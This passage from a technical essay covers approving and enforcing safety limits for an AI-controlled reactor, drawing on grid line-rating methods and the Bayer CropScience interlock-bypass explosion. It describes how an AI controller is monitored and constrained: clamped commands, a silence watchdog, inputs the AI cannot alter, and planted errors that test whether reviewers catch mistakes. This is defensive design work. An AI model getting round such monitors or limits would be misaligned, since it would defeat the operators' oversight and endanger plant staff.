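For example, a transmission line that is allowed to reach 100 °C might carry about 1,150 amps when the air is 20 °C, 1,000 amps at 40 °C, and about 960 amps at 45 °C. A fixed limit of 1,000 amps wastes capacity on a mild day and allows overloading on a very hot one. FERC's *Managing Transmission Line Ratings* (2022), known as Order 881, criticizes fixed and seasonal ratings for both problems.

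The order defines a rating as a limit "computed in accordance with a written transmission line rating methodology". People write this method, and the grid company must then recalculate the limits for the next ten days at least every hour, using the forecast air temperature and leaving out the sun's heat at night. If safety requires it, the company may temporarily depart from the method and use a different rating, but it must post that rating where other grid users with access can find it. Emergency ratings allow extra current up to a hard limit for a stated time.

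PJM, a large American grid operator, implements the method as a table. In *FERC Order 881 Markets Implementation Update and Extension Request*, Fernandez (2025) explains that line owners supply day and night ratings for every 5 °F from −55 to 130 °F, which makes 76 entries for each kind of rating. The forecast determines which entry applies. In the day-ahead market, seasonal ratings are used if the hourly ones are missing. A reviewer can read all 76 entries before any of them takes effect, which nobody could do with the output of a model that keeps learning.

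PJM also introduced the tables in a way that an AI-controlled plant could copy. *FERC-881* (Le, 2026) describes how owners loaded the new tables into a training copy of the system by 10 December 2025 while the old ones stayed in service. If an owner changed an old table, it had to make the same change in the new one, either immediately or during a check every week or two. PJM (2026) reports that it switched to the new tables on 4 March.

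Approving a method isn't necessarily quicker than approving a number. PJM switched more than four years after FERC issued the order in December 2021, following delays with its new market software. RTO Insider's *ambient-adjusted ratings (AARs)* reports that MISO, another grid operator, got an extension of almost three years. In a statement published by FERC, one commissioner accepted that such delays were industry-wide. The gain may justify the effort. Utility Dive cites an estimate from a company that sells grid technology that weather-adjusted ratings can add 15 to 40% to a line's capacity compared with fixed ones.

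The two approaches suit different limits. An error in a method can affect every line at once, whereas an error in one plant's limit affects only that plant. The reactor's 105 °C limit depends on chemistry that rarely changes, so people should approve the number itself. The most feed that the cooling jacket can handle depends on the water temperature, so a table would work better there, with the hot-day figure of 7 kg/min as the backup if the water thermometer fails. The forecast or measurement that selects the table entry must come from a source the AI can't alter.

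### How a bypass became a habit

People can weaken the envelope in practice even when the formal procedure is sound. The explosion at Bayer CropScience, which happened after an interlock was bypassed, shows how this can start with an unfinished change.

According to the CSB, the vessel in which Bayer broke down waste methomyl in hot solvent originally had a minimum temperature of 85 °C. Early runs didn't break down enough of the chemical, and later studies found that the right temperature was 135 °C, so engineers added a heater. More than one operator told investigators that the heater could reach only about 130 °C.

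The interlock therefore blocked the feed even at the highest temperature the equipment could reach. Some operators bypassed it when the solvent was within 5 to 10 degrees of the target and opened the feed valve by hand. The reaction's own heat then supplied the last few degrees. This worked and became normal. The Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion* (2011) quotes the investigations manager saying it had happened before "with managers' knowledge".

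On the day of the explosion, however, the crew hadn't filled the vessel with solvent or heated it. Programmers had left a second interlock bypassed, one that required the liquid to be circulating. Feed began to flow at about 4 a.m., and the night shift didn't tell the day shift. When the crew started the circulation pump that evening, the contents were at 60 to 65 °C.

The temperature then began to climb because the methomyl and another chemical were decomposing. The operator took the rise as a sign that the heater was working, but a valve on the heater's steam supply was closed. The vessel exploded at 10:33 p.m. CSB estimates that its contents were at least 40% methomyl by weight, although its designers had sized the relief device for less than 2%.

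The earlier bypasses had shown only that a slightly cool start could pass without an accident when the vessel was full of hot solvent, not when it was cold and had no solvent in it. The staff skipped the required trial run with solvent alone, which would have filled and heated the vessel and should have revealed the closed steam valve.

The interlock guarded against a real hazard, but the weak heater made it almost impossible to satisfy. The company needed a stronger heater or a properly reviewed lower limit. CSB says that bypassing a safety interlock required a password the operators didn't have, but they bypassed this one anyway.

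### Keeping temporary changes temporary

Time in bypass can matter more than the quality of the equipment. Suppose the reactor's trip fails 1% of the time when it is in service, and crews bypass it for 18 days a year, or about 5% of the time. The chance that it won't work when needed rises to about 6%. Halving the bypass time would reduce that chance more than installing a perfect valve. If the bypasses fall mostly during startups, when the trip is more likely to be needed, the true figure is higher.

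Each bypass should therefore have a reason, an owner, a substitute protection and an end time, after which the monitor automatically restores the limit. If someone extends the same bypass a second time, the plant should review it as a permanent change. Repeated requests may mean that the equipment can't meet the limit, as was the case at Bayer.

Limits can also creep upwards after harmless exceedances. Suppose the reactor reads 107 °C three times without harm, and someone then proposes a limit of 110 °C. Harmless runs rarely test the worst case, so evidence for a higher limit should concern the damage point or one of the allowances.

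The newer risk is that reviewers will approve changes without scrutinizing them, because an AI can draft a change with a tidy justification in seconds. A reviewer who receives 40 drafts a month and finds the first 30 sound will probably read the rest less carefully. CISA states that "humans are responsible for functional safety", but a reviewer's signature doesn't show that anyone has checked the numbers.

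The plant can measure how often reviewers miss errors. An engineer outside the review team could add drafts with known errors, with a block that stops any of them from reaching the monitor. If the reviewer catches all 20 planted errors in a year, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If the reviewer misses five, the plant has found a serious weakness in its review at no risk. Giving reviewers fewer drafts would also help, as would having them work out the limit themselves before they see the AI's figure.

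### A specification for the illustrative reactor

The table lists the reactor's limits. If the level gauge is accurate to within 2% of a full tank, the minimum level for full feed rises from the earlier 93% to 95%. The limits on unreacted feed allow for the feed that arrives while the valve closes, and the lower limit applies when there is less liquid to absorb the heat. Capping the feed at 4.5 kg/min also makes the three-minute watchdog safe in a half-full tank, because the tank would then warm by only 1.8 °C per minute without cooling.

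The page should carry a version number, the name of the person who approved it and the date of the next review. None of the owners should earn a bonus that depends on output.

| Variable | Limit | Reason | Action | Owner | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High temperature | Reading of 105 °C | Decomposition begins at 120 °C | Close feed, full cooling | Process safety engineer | Every 3 months: inject a high reading and time the valve |
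| Low temperature | No feed below 65 °C | Feed barely reacts below 60 °C | Close feed only | Process safety engineer | Before each startup: command feed with the supply shut off by hand |
| Rate of warming | 1.5 °C/min over 2 minutes | Normal warming stays below 1 °C/min | Close feed, full cooling | Control engineer | Every 3 months: inject a rising signal |
| Time below 72 °C with feed on | 8 minutes, with a reset after 20 unbroken minutes above | Unreacted feed builds up | Close feed only | Process safety engineer | Every 3 months: inject a cool reading with brief rises |
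| Estimated unreacted feed | 45 kg, or 24 kg if the tank is less than 95% full | Stored feed can release its heat later | Close feed only | Process engineer | Monthly: compare the flow meter with weighed deliveries |
| Contents of the tank | Full feed above 95%, 4.5 kg/min from 50 to 95%, none below 50% | Less liquid heats up faster | Reduce or close feed | Process engineer | Every 6 months: compare the gauge with the pressure at the bottom |
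| AI's feed command | Within 1 kg/min of the operator's value, rising by at most 1 kg/min each minute | Contains a bad command | Clamp, then hand over after 10 corrections in an hour | Control engineer | Weekly: send a command above the cap at a random time |
| Cooling water | Flowing whenever feed is on | Loss of flow comes before the tank warms | Close feed | Instrument engineer | Every 3 months: simulate a loss of flow |
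| Gap between thermometers | 4 °C | A larger gap means that one is faulty | Close feed only | Instrument engineer | Every 3 months: offset one signal by 5 °C |
| Silence from the AI | 3 minutes | The last command may no longer suit the plant | Hand over to the backup controller | Control engineer | Monthly: stop the AI's signal |
| Closing time of the feed valve | 50 seconds | The 105 °C limit assumes a one-minute response | No feed until repaired | Maintenance manager | Every 3 months: time a full closing |
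| Time on the backup controller | 10 days | The risk of failure grows each day | Safe state, unless someone outside the shift extends it | Operations manager | Yearly: let the timer expire in a drill |
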